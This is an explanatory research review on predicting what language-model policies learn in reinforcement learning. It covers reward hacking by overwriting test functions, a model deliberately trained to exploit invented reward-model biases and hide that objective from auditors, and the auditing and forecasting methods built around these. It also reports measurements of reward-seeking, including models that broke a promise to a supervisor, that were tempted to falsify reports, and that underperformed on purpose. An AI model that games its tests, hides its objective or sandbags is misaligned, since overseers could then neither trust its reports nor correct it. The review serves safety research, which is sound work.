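The Tulu reward model gave the largest improvement for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest for the other. However, the difference between the two lowest figures in the bottom row is within the noise.

The increase in the reward model's own score is more relevant than quality for forecasting habits, because a policy picks up a reward model's mistakes along with its good judgments. Variance also predicted this increase better than it predicted quality. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the largest increase in its own score with every starting policy. With the fine-tuned Llama, its variance was 0.64 and its score rose by 0.90. With the Instruct version, both figures were 0.34. The researchers rescaled the rewards separately for each starting policy, so comparisons between policies are only rough.

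### Habits that earn the same reward

With more than two responses, each logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward. When two responses earn the same reward, training can therefore increase the lead of the one that started out more common. Suppose responses A and B both earn 1, everything else earns 0, and the policy starts with A at 20% and B at 10%. The average reward is 0.3, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.14 and B's at 0.07, and A becomes more than twice as common as B. In the ideal policy, A would stay exactly twice as common.

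Geodesic, an alignment research group, explored these dynamics in a toy model published in 2026. In one case, honest work succeeds 80% of the time, earning an average reward of 0.8, while a hack always earns 1. If the policy initially chooses honest work 20% of the time and the hack 2% of the time, its average reward is 0.18. The logit for honest work then rises at a rate of 0.124, and the logit for the hack at only 0.016. Once honest work dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8, so training barely reinforces honest work, and the hack slowly takes over. Stopping training early would produce an honest policy, even though the hack earned more from the start. When Geodesic sampled responses instead of using exact gradients, runs from the same starting point sometimes ended with different habits, depending on which responses were sampled early. The group warns that a toy model doesn't prove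 that language models behave this way.

### Cues that attach to a tool

A policy can also learn a habit that the reward does not score. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. After training, they attached the cue to questions of the other kind and counted needless tool calls.

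When factual questions had carried a label imitating a web index entry in training, adding that label to GSM8K problems raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. Two other cues attached to factual questions raised it by 9.5 and 20.1 percentage points. Code-like cues attached to the mathematics problems had little effect on needless Python calls.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use reliably.

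However, the agent learned to search well in the same run in which it picked up the cue, and flat accuracy in mathematics does not show that it used Python badly. It may already have been about as good with Python as this training could make it. In that case, whether the agent learns the cue would depend on whether training is still reinforcing the tool. Each time a search earns reward on a question with the cue, the update can strengthen the link between the cue and searching, and this can rarely happen with a tool that training barely reinforces. Starting from a model already skilled with Python would help to separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues did not vary competence directly, and they trained only once per setting.

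In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues attached the code-like cues to the factual questions, and needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The task, the tool and the reward were the same as before, and each cue predicted the need for search equally well. The cues differed mainly in what they already meant to the model. Interpreting the reward could not have revealed this, because the reward did not depend on the cues or on tool use.

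Contrary evidence also weakened the shortcut, as Cruz and colleagues had found for spurious features. When the cue was an instruction to put the answer in tags, the shortcut nearly disappeared once 30% of the questions with that cue were mathematics problems.

### Pushes from other prompts

The two-response example treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), using a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, a faulty checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors per prompt fixed.

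Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer. When all 64 prompts shared one wrong answer, the share after training was 16.0%, a change within the margin of error. The gap was much larger under GRPO with sampled responses, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

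Li and colleagues then gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, so that no prompt could affect another. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference, and even the answer accepted for every prompt became less common.

To see how the prompts interact, let V be the policy's average reward, which here is the share of its answers that the checker accepts. Assume that V is the same for every prompt and that all prompts affect one another equally. Where the checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns 1 − V more than average, and where the checker rejects it, V less. Weight each push by the probability that the policy writes the answer on that prompt, add them up, and the result is

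total push = (sum of the answer's probabilities over all prompts) × (share of that sum on accepting prompts − V)

Suppose the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on 16 of the 64 prompts and V is 0.5. If the starting model writes that answer 4% of the time on every prompt, the checker accepts a 0.25 share of those answers, and training makes the answer rarer. If the model instead writes it 10% of the time on the 16 accepting prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, the share is 0.77 and training makes the answer more common, even though the checker is the same. Once training raises V above 0.77, further training makes the answer rarer in the second case too.

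Li and colleagues found this pattern when the starting model gave a wrong answer with the same probability on every prompt. Training on shared parameters then suppressed that answer even when it was accepted on half the prompts. The equation omits other effects that are about as large, so it can indicate the likely direction of a change but can't reliably predict its size. The learning rate also mattered. With the optimizer used in the main runs, tripling it increased the universally accepted answer's gain from a small amount to 60 points.

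Learned reward models can create the same conflict between prompts. Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spacing on some topics and penalizes it on others, so training a policy on all of them would both encourage and discourage triple spacing. The net effect would depend partly on where the policy already writes extra spaces.

The starting model also affects which errors a developer should repair first. Li and colleagues studied a checker that accepted two wrong answers per prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each. They compared removing the shared answer with removing the prompt-specific ones, and each repair removed 64 errors. After training, the policy was right 98.7% of the time with the shared answer removed and 90.9% of the time with the prompt-specific answers removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38.

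## A policy that learned about reward model biases from documents

A starting model can also contain information about reward models. Researchers publish a great deal about the mistakes that reward models make, and later language models train on that text. A policy might then pick up a habit because it has read that reward models like it, even if its own reward never favored the habit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a policy of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). (Samuel Marks led this study. A different Marks led the film-review experiments described earlier.)

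Researchers invented 52 biases and taught a model that real reward models have them. These supposedly included favoring recipes that contain chocolate, answers that give the population of any country they mention, and Python code whose variable names break the language's usual style. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and tested whether it also acted on the other five.

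### Three stages of training

The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already finished its ordinary training. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents for it, including paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts. They described a world in which an Oxford study had found the 52 biases in reward models across the industry, and made clear that users did not share the reward models' preferences. After one pass over the documents, Haiku gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the documents an average probability of 90%, up from 42%. The researchers call information absorbed in this way the model's beliefs.

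In the second stage, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned the document-trained model on examples of its own answers. To produce these, they told the model to maximize its reward model score and to plan each answer in hidden notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes, kept the answers, and trained the model to give such answers without being told to. They also tried to remove every conversation in which a held-out bias could have applied. For example, they filtered out Spanish conversations because one held-out bias concerned answers in Spanish.

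The last stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning without a learned reward model. A Claude model checked each response for the 47 trained biases, and a fixed rule turned the result into a reward. The rule gave the most weight to reward models' supposed tendency to give low scores to responses admitting that reward model errors affect a model's behavior, because the researchers wanted a policy that would hide its objective from auditors.

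The table gives the exploitation rate, which is the share of responses showing a bias among those where it could apply.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The documents alone barely changed the model's behavior, partly because each one came after a tag that marked it as a document. Without the tag, exploitation rose at this stage too.

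The held-out biases rose by 28 points and the trained ones by 14, but there were only five held-out biases, and some may be easy to act on. One requires the policy to leave climate change out of discussions of the environment, and another to compliment users who write in Chinese. The difference therefore doesn't show that a policy learns unrewarded habits more easily.

### Whether anything reinforced the held-out biases

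When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the held-out rate rose only from 17% to 20%. When they held out two other sets of five biases, the rate again rose with the documents, but it fell without them. The documents were therefore necessary for most of the effect.

A manual check found that a few fine-tuning examples showing held-out biases had slipped through the filter. A model that had read about those biases might learn them faster from a handful of examples, so Marks and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on examples and went straight from the documents to reinforcement learning. The held-out biases still became more common.

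That run has a different weakness, because the researchers did not filter responses during reinforcement learning. Held-out biases did not affect the reward, but a response could show one and also earn reward for a trained bias. Suppose the policy writes half of its Spanish answers in a style meant to please reward models. Each of those answers has a 60% chance of showing a trained bias and an independent 60% chance of including a color word, the held-out bias for Spanish. In the other half, both chances are 20%. Overall, 50% of answers with a color word show the trained bias, compared with 33% of those without a color word. Training would therefore reinforce color words, even though adding one never changes an answer's reward.

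Marks and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They think any such correlation probably comes from the policy associating both kinds of bias with pleasing reward models, since most documents discussed only one bias. If so, the belief still explains the result, but the reward helped to spread it. The fine-tuning stage avoids this problem because it involved no reward, but it used the contaminated examples, so no single run rules out both explanations.

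### Biases announced in the prompt

A second test used biases that did not appear in training. Marks and colleagues gave the policy several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor a particular feature, such as code blocks or the word "riveting". They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer contained that feature. For comparison, they attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and language learners.

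Before fine-tuning, the model followed preferences attributed to reward models about as often as those attributed to other groups. By the end of training, the difference had grown by 11 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the policy responds to information about reward models in particular. The results on held-out biases could not show this alone, because a policy that had learned to imitate any odd behavior described in the documents would also show those biases.

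The difference also grew, though by less on average, in models that had never seen the documents, which complicates this interpretation. Marks and colleagues can't explain why this happened. They suggest it may be related to the general decline in answer quality during heavy training, but that would not explain why reward models had more influence than mathematicians.

### The replication on Llama

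Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled four responses with an instruction to maximize the reward model score and two without it, counted the biases in each, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They trained on 46 biases and held out five.

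DPO made both the trained and the held-out biases more common. Fine-tuning only on the high-scoring responses made the trained biases more common but the held-out ones rarer than they had been after training on the documents. Haiku's held-out rate, by contrast, rose from 20% to 34% during the same kind of fine-tuning.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that imperfect filtering is responsible. If the filter detected held-out biases more reliably than missed opportunities to apply them, the remaining examples would include many missed opportunities, and fine-tuning would teach the model not to apply those biases. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so an opportunity missed in both has little effect. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, a small flaw in the training data may be enough to reverse the direction in which an unrewarded habit changes.

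The test with new biases in the prompt mostly failed on Llama. The policy followed preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more often than those attributed to others, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The replication supports the claim that habits described in documents can spread without direct reward, but gives little support to the claim that the policy does whatever it believes reward models score highly. Llama may have learned something narrower, such as acting out the behaviors in those documents.

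### What would have predicted the held-out habits

Someone who analyzed the reward that Haiku actually received would have found 47 preferences. They would have measured a bias strength of zero on edited pairs for the five held-out biases, and naturally predicted no change in them. Someone who read the documents would have listed all 52 biases and correctly predicted that the held-out ones would become more common.

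The average reward gap in the starting policy's own responses might also have been a warning sign. In the color-word example, that gap is positive even though the bias strength is zero. But the gap would be useful only if the policy already showed both habits together before reinforcement learning, and it could not explain a rise during fine-tuning, which used no reward.

An accurate interpretation of a real reward model would have been even more misleading, because it would have predicted the opposite of what the policy learned. Marks and colleagues left such a model out of the training because real reward models penalize responses that exploit these invented biases. The policy's behavior here depended more on the documents it had read than on what real reward models prefer, at least while the reward matched most of their claims.

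All the training runs reinforced 47 of the 52 biases, so the policy had plenty of evidence that acting on the documents earned reward. The researchers did not test what happens when the reward matches the documents on only five of the biases, or contradicts them on some. In ordinary training, a policy's beliefs about its reward model would probably be partly right, and the size of the effect would depend on how often acting on those beliefs earned reward.

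Publishing a list of reward model biases, as Wang and colleagues did for Skywork-V2-8B, could encourage the behaviors it describes. Future models may train on the list, and if they also learn to produce whatever reward models score highly, they could pick up those behaviors even when trained against a reward model without the biases. This is speculative, because the Haiku policy trained on half a million documents about reward model biases, while a real model might train on a few papers.

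### Reading the policy instead of the reward

Nobody in either study examined the internals of a reward model. Researchers interpreted the policy instead, as part of a game in which four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the policy's weights and training data all succeeded, the fastest in 90 minutes. That team's researcher gave the policy a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviors, looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active, and found one that responded to text about reward model biases. The fourth team could only query the policy and never found the cause.

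Marks and colleagues later discovered that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence would have found the same documents. But the features worked in some cases where the search failed. Features for reward model biases were active while the policy wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, and two of them were active on more than 90% of the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Changing such features also changed how likely the policy was to show the biases, but often in the wrong direction, so that strengthening a feature suppressed the behavior it seemed to promote. The researchers don't know why.

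In the Llama replication, one feature was active wherever the policy exploited a bias, whether by quoting a population, adding a needless decimal place or urging the user to vote. The autoencoder had been trained on the original Llama, not on the documents. In that model, the feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so a reader would not have connected it to reward models from its label alone.

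All these results may depend on how the policy learned about the biases. A commenter on the summary post for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* objected that the audit relied heavily on the training data and might fail for habits acquired during reinforcement learning. One of the researchers agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly quite important. If a policy instead learned its reward model's biases by trial and error, there would be no such documents for auditors to find.

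### Testing whether a policy pursues approval

The more a policy acts on its beliefs about its reward, the more a forecaster needs to consider them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to measure how much a policy acts on these beliefs. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a policy represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a monitor. Scoring well does not by itself make a policy reward-seeking, because the policy could have learned rewarded habits without representing the grader.

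The obvious test is to train a model on documents saying that the grader prefers some style of code and see whether the model adopts that style. This test failed in early experiments on models that researchers had built to please one known party, such as OpenAI's leadership. The models responded about equally to documents about any party, so the test could not show which one they were trying to please. One model, trained on documents saying that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law and used the style.

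Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature f and, say, the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Writing R for the share of responses that show f, the measure is

grader gap = logit R(grader prefers f, developer opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, developer prefers it)

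where logit R is the log of R / (1 − R). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The features were matters of taste in Python, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other strong reason to choose one. The documents described only what each party prefers and never showed a model acting on it.

### What the grader gap showed

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during reinforcement learning, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

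The gap might have grown because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. The small changes in the other gaps don't rule this out, because a model that gave users and leadership equal weight would show no gap however well it remembered both. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the growth.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but cannot finish the work without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

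| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. But 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it less honest. They made it much more honest when they said that the grader rewards honesty. Results were similar on a second task, which tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report.

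Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models on coding problems that they could pass by altering the tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than altering tests.

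The Haiku policy had earned reward for acting on most of its documents, but the o3 checkpoints changed their coding style without receiving any reward for it. They had only read that graders prefer, for instance, single quotation marks, and the later checkpoints were more inclined to comply. This is the most important point for forecasting, because a forecast based on the reward from their earlier training could not have included this habit.

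### How far the measurement can be trusted

The method did not always give the right answer in tests where the researchers knew it. They trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please the user slightly favored the grader over the user on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and pleasing the user was the least well learned of the three dispositions. They may be right, but they chose this explanation after seeing the result, which makes the validation less convincing.

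Each measurement is also of a model that has just trained on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, but the conclusion is about the model before that training. The team's follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), gives an example of how this can go wrong. In that example, documents stated that developers would make Kimi K2.5 unlearn abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. In its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened and had left it less capable, so it did badly on purpose. The documents changed its behavior, but through a different belief from the intended one.

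Models also often failed to recall the documents during harder tasks, even when they could answer direct questions about them. A small gap may therefore mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or only that its reasoning didn't take the grader into account. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

The grader gap also cannot show why a model seeks approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or use it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. To tell these apart, the follow-up proposes changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that uses approval as a means should stop trying to please graders it believes have no such power, while one that values approval for its own sake should behave the same either way.

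## Forecasting the outcome of training without interpreting the reward model

A developer can try to forecast what a policy will learn without looking inside the reward model, by combining its scores with other information, such as policies already trained on other rewards or records of smaller training runs. Two methods published in autumn 2026 work this way, and both were tested by comparing their forecasts with policies trained on the reward in question. Few studies that interpret reward models include such a comparison.

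Both methods forecast the outcome before the run starts, whereas some others need checkpoints from a run in progress. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, forecast cheating on programming tests by asking successive checkpoints whether a solution is correct and whether the tests would accept it. The research group EleutherAI used early checkpoints to predict which exploits a model would learn. However, it trained the model on examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and it worried that its prediction task was too easy.

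### Multiplying policies that already exist

PoEM starts from several policies that developers have trained from one reference policy, each on a different reward. Suppose a new reward is a weighted sum of two old ones:

r_new = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂

After ideal training, a policy's log-ratio equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Dividing the equation above by β and replacing each reward with the matching log-ratio gives

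log(π_new / π₀) = α₁ log(π₁ / π₀) + α₂ log(π₂ / π₀) + constant

and taking exponentials gives

π_new = π₀ × (π₁ / π₀)^α₁ × (π₂ / π₀)^α₂ / Z

Adding rewards therefore corresponds to multiplying policies. The table gives a worked example for a prompt with three possible responses, where β = 1 and both weights are 1.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | New reward | Predicted policy |
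|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 40% | 1.000 | 25% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 12% | 1.693 | 30% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 48% | 2.504 | 45% |

Policy 1 makes response C 0.75 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and policy 2 makes it 2.4 times as likely, so C's weight is 0.2 × 0.75 × 2.4 = 0.36. The weights for A and B are 0.20 and 0.24. Dividing each of the three weights by their total, 0.80, gives the last column. Averaging the two policies' probabilities would make C the least likely response.

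Normally the developer knows the new reward's scores but not the weights. From A to B, the score rises by 0.693, while the log-ratio rises by 1.386 for policy 1 and falls by 0.693 for policy 2. So 1.386 times the first weight minus 0.693 times the second must equal 0.693. The step from A to C gives a second equation, and weights of 1 and 1 solve both. With real data, Hamidieh and colleagues sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, subtract each prompt's average to remove the constants, and find the weights by regression. In their tests, about 100 prompts were nearly enough.

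The ideal formula could produce the last column from the reference policy and the scores alone, but only because this prompt has three responses. A real prompt has too many possible responses to score them all. PoEM instead multiplies the policies' probabilities one token at a time as it generates a response, so it needs the new reward only to find the weights. This approximates the exact product, but in six settings where Hamidieh and colleagues estimated that product, the approximation was closer to the trained policy.

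### Checking whether the old policies are enough

A new reward is rarely an exact sum of old ones, so Hamidieh and colleagues compute a coverage score before relying on a forecast:

coverage = 1 − (squared error of the fitted reward) / (squared variation in the true reward)

They measure both quantities within each prompt, on prompts held out from the regression. In the example above, two weights can reproduce any three scores perfectly, so a good fit on the responses used to choose the weights would mean nothing. Coverage is 1 when the old policies' log-ratios fully account for the new reward on the held-out prompts, and near 0 when they explain almost none of it.

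### How close the forecasts came

Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each reward, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a policy in the ordinary way and compared it with PoEM's. They measured the share of the trained policy's reward gain that PoEM recovered. They also measured the KL divergence of PoEM's policy from the trained policy and compared it with the reference policy's.

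On weighted sums of reward models, PoEM recovered 0.78 to 1.08 of the reward gain. For all eleven sums, it was also closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Its median distance from the trained policy was 29% of the reference policy's for eight of the sums and 58% for the other three, which combined ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety scores. A policy can therefore get about the right reward and still write noticeably different text. For policies trained with DPO on simple text rules, PoEM recovered most of the reward gain but was closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was in only 13 of 32 cases.

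In a test on mathematics problems, PoEM directly forecast one habit of the trained policy, the length of its answers. The reward combined correctness with a preference for shorter answers, in three different proportions. PoEM's accuracy on the problems was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average answer length was within 15 tokens. The best single existing policy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. Because the reward scored length explicitly, the test shows that PoEM can predict a trade-off between two known goals, but not that it can predict a side effect.

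Hamidieh and colleagues also forecast the result of training against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using policies trained against five smaller reward models from the same family. PoEM matched the trained policy's reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to that policy than a second training run was. However, the smaller reward models had been trained on the same preference data as the large one, and the best of them alone explained 84% of the variation in the large model's scores within a prompt. With nine policies trained against other groups' reward models, PoEM recovered only 60% of the gain. Picking the best of 16 responses from the reference policy recovered 70%, without any trained policies.

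The large model appears to be the one in which Wang and colleagues found a preference for triple spacing and invented quotations. If so, a policy for testing their list of biases already exists, although its training prompts may not have included the narrow topics on which they measured many of them.

### New rewards outside the old set

A harder test was to leave out one policy at a time and predict it from the others. "Closer" in the table means closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was.

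| Policies | Coverage | Median share of gain recovered | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on text rules | Higher | 0.55 | 9 of 9 |
| | Lower | 0.22 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO on text rules | Higher | 0.69 | 3 of 9 |
| | Lower | 0.29 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO on reward models | Higher | 0.60 | 4 of 5 |
| | Lower | 0.43 | 3 of 5 |

Hamidieh and colleagues count a forecast as a failure if it recovers less than half the gain and ends no closer than the reference policy. By this lenient standard, 3 of the 23 forecasts with higher coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage.

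Coverage is therefore a useful warning, but a developer with a single new reward model would have trouble applying it. The cutoff for the text rules was a coverage of 0.3. All ten reward models were below that, so Hamidieh and colleagues split them at the median of a modified score instead. Another four reward models each had coverage below 0.12, yet PoEM recovered 56 to 83% of the gain because those reward models largely agree with one another.

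### Policies differ in fewer ways than their rewards

PoEM can sometimes predict a policy even when the old rewards don't add up to the new one. To find out why, Hamidieh and colleagues compared how many independent ways the rewards differ with how many ways the policies differ. They measured this with the effective rank, which counts directions of variation but gives less weight to minor ones. The effective rank is 2 when two directions each carry half the variation, and about 1.4 when one carries 90% and the other 10%.

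For 20 policies trained with GRPO on different text rules, the log-ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards. The policies' behavior changed in overlapping ways even though the changes to their weights were almost unrelated. The ten policies trained on public reward models showed a similar pattern. When Hamidieh and colleagues left one out, the other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in its reward, while the other nine log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in its log-ratio.

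One explanation they suggest is that a reference policy has only a few directions that are easy to amplify. Another is that training moves a policy in some directions regardless of the reward. Clay and colleagues' experiments with random rewards make the second explanation plausible. Adding policies trained on random rewards to the comparison would help test it.

Under either explanation, two reward models could differ in many preferences and still produce similar policies, so someone interpreting the reward models would predict too many differences in behavior from a list of their differences. However, the evidence comes from short training runs on one small model, and the gap narrowed when Hamidieh and colleagues measured it on text from the trained policies. For the ten reward models, the effective rank was then 6.1 for the policies and 8.0 for the rewards.

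### Side effects and rare flaws

Hamidieh and colleagues write that previewing effects the reward does not measure would be most useful, but that they have not tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects. If no existing policy has changed how often it uses triple spaces, for example, every log-ratio for triple spaces is zero, and no choice of weights can make the predicted policy use them more. A quirk found only in the new reward model is therefore the hardest for PoEM to predict.

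Coverage may not reveal such a quirk either. Suppose one response in 10,000 exploits a flaw that adds 1 point of reward, and β is 0.1. Ideal training multiplies the odds of that response by about 22,000, so roughly 69% of the trained policy's responses exploit the flaw. But a sample of 1,600 responses, about the size used for the text rules, has about an 85% chance of containing no example of it. The regression could then fit the sampled scores well and still miss the flaw that most of the trained policy's responses exploit.

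### Simulating when cheating takes over

PoEM predicts the end result of training, but not when a particular exploit will begin. SimHack predicts this for an exploit that developers already know about. Deng and colleagues developed it with data from 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the policy could cheat by writing its own version of the function that tests its code. They define the onset of an exploit as the first training step at which the policy cheats in at least half of its responses.

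The simulator does not model the network. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that a response is correct, cheats or does neither. Each simulated training step has three parts:

1. It selects problems in the order that the planned run would use, and draws a set of responses for each problem from the stored probabilities.
2. It gives each response credit by comparing its reward with the rest of its group, as GRPO does.
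3. It uses these credits to update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch.

The update works on offsets, which start at zero and are added to the log-odds of being correct or cheating rather than doing neither. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

new offset = old offset + step size × (a × old offset + b)

Here a strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the batch, so rewarding cheating on one problem can make cheating more likely on another. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of cheating on a problem and a 39% chance of solving it. If the offset for cheating reaches 3 and the offset for correct answers reaches 1, the chances rise to about 11% and 57%.

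Deng and colleagues fit the rules for a and b to reference runs by maximizing the probability of the behavior recorded at each step. In the main test, they used ten runs of the small model with one training recipe to forecast the outcomes of eight recipes for the larger model. They simulated each recipe 100 times and scored the forecasts against the median of five real runs. For comparison, they made forecasts from five other real runs of the same recipe.

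| Forecast from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for early onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 | 8.3% |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 7.9% |

The simulation could predict the outcome more accurately than real training runs because the median of five real runs is noisy, while 100 simulated runs average out most of the simulator's own randomness. With enough real runs, real training would be the more accurate predictor. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because cheating never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the average errors would be about 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs.

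SimHack had almost no advantage in the last column, which matters most to a developer who wants to stop training in time. That column scores forecasts of the step by which one run in five has reached the onset, and penalizes forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as those that are too early.

### What SimHack needs

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. The 133 GPU-hours don't include the sampling used to estimate the starting probabilities for each problem, which the simulator also needs. For these, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total and 17 times as many as an average training run in their dataset produced. However, sampling takes less compute than training, and one set of samples serves every recipe that starts from the same policy.

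SimHack can also compare training plans. Deng and colleagues designed several orderings of the training problems by hand to delay cheating, and used the simulator to pick four of them. In real training, cheating began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orderings, including random order and easiest first. They don't report training with the hand-designed orderings that the simulator rejected, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator's choices and how much from the designs.

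The method depends on a detector that can label each response as cheating, and on reference runs that use the same pool of problems. A habit that nobody has defined would fall under one of the other two labels and go unnoticed. Deng and colleagues tested the method only on programming, where running the code gives a fairly clear label. Flattery or an invented quotation would be harder to label reliably.

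### Whether the starting rate would do

Counting how often the starting policy cheats is much simpler than running a simulator. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports good results with this method. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word per run. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just short of half after 100 steps.

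Ranking the words by starting rate correctly predicted the order in which they spread, but these runs differed only in the rewarded word. When Prime Intellect instead kept the word fixed and changed how it graded the visible writing task, the word took between 38 and 77 steps to reach half of the responses. It spread fastest when the visible task was so hard that the policy could get almost no reward from it.

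This helps explain why the starting rate did not determine the onset in Deng and colleagues' runs. A count made before training can't reflect most changes to the recipe, such as a new order of problems.

Prime Intellect's data don't fully support its further conclusion that no behavior is too rare to be exploited. With 128 responses per step, a word found in 0.16% of stories appears about once every five steps, but a word found in one story per million would probably not appear at all in 100 steps.

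### The push at the starting policy

A third kind of forecast uses the starting policy's responses and the credit training would give them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of resource-intensive checks among responses that had passed a less intensive test. They started with policies that already cheated in about a quarter of their responses, and penalized any cheating they caught.

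Their predictor, the hack mass, adds up the GRPO credit of the cheating responses in each group, divides by the group's size and sums over groups. Suppose 4 of 16 responses cheat and the other 12 fail. Each cheating response gets a credit of 1.68, so the group contributes 4 × 1.68 / 16, or 0.42. If a check catches all four, the penalty reverses the credit and the group contributes −0.42. If every group had the same split, the total would turn negative once checks covered more than half of the groups.

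This kind of push also explained the spread of step breaks in Du and colleagues' mathematics runs. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, a group's hack mass is the covariance between cheating and reward among its responses. Shapira and colleagues use this covariance to predict the direction of change under weak optimization.

Li and colleagues computed the hack mass on about 1,000 prompts with the policy frozen at its starting point. They predicted that cheating would fall below 2% by the last ten of 40 training steps if the value was negative, and would stay at 10% or more if it was positive. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded 16 of these predictions in advance, and 13 of those were right. In the other three runs, the cheating rate ended between the two thresholds.

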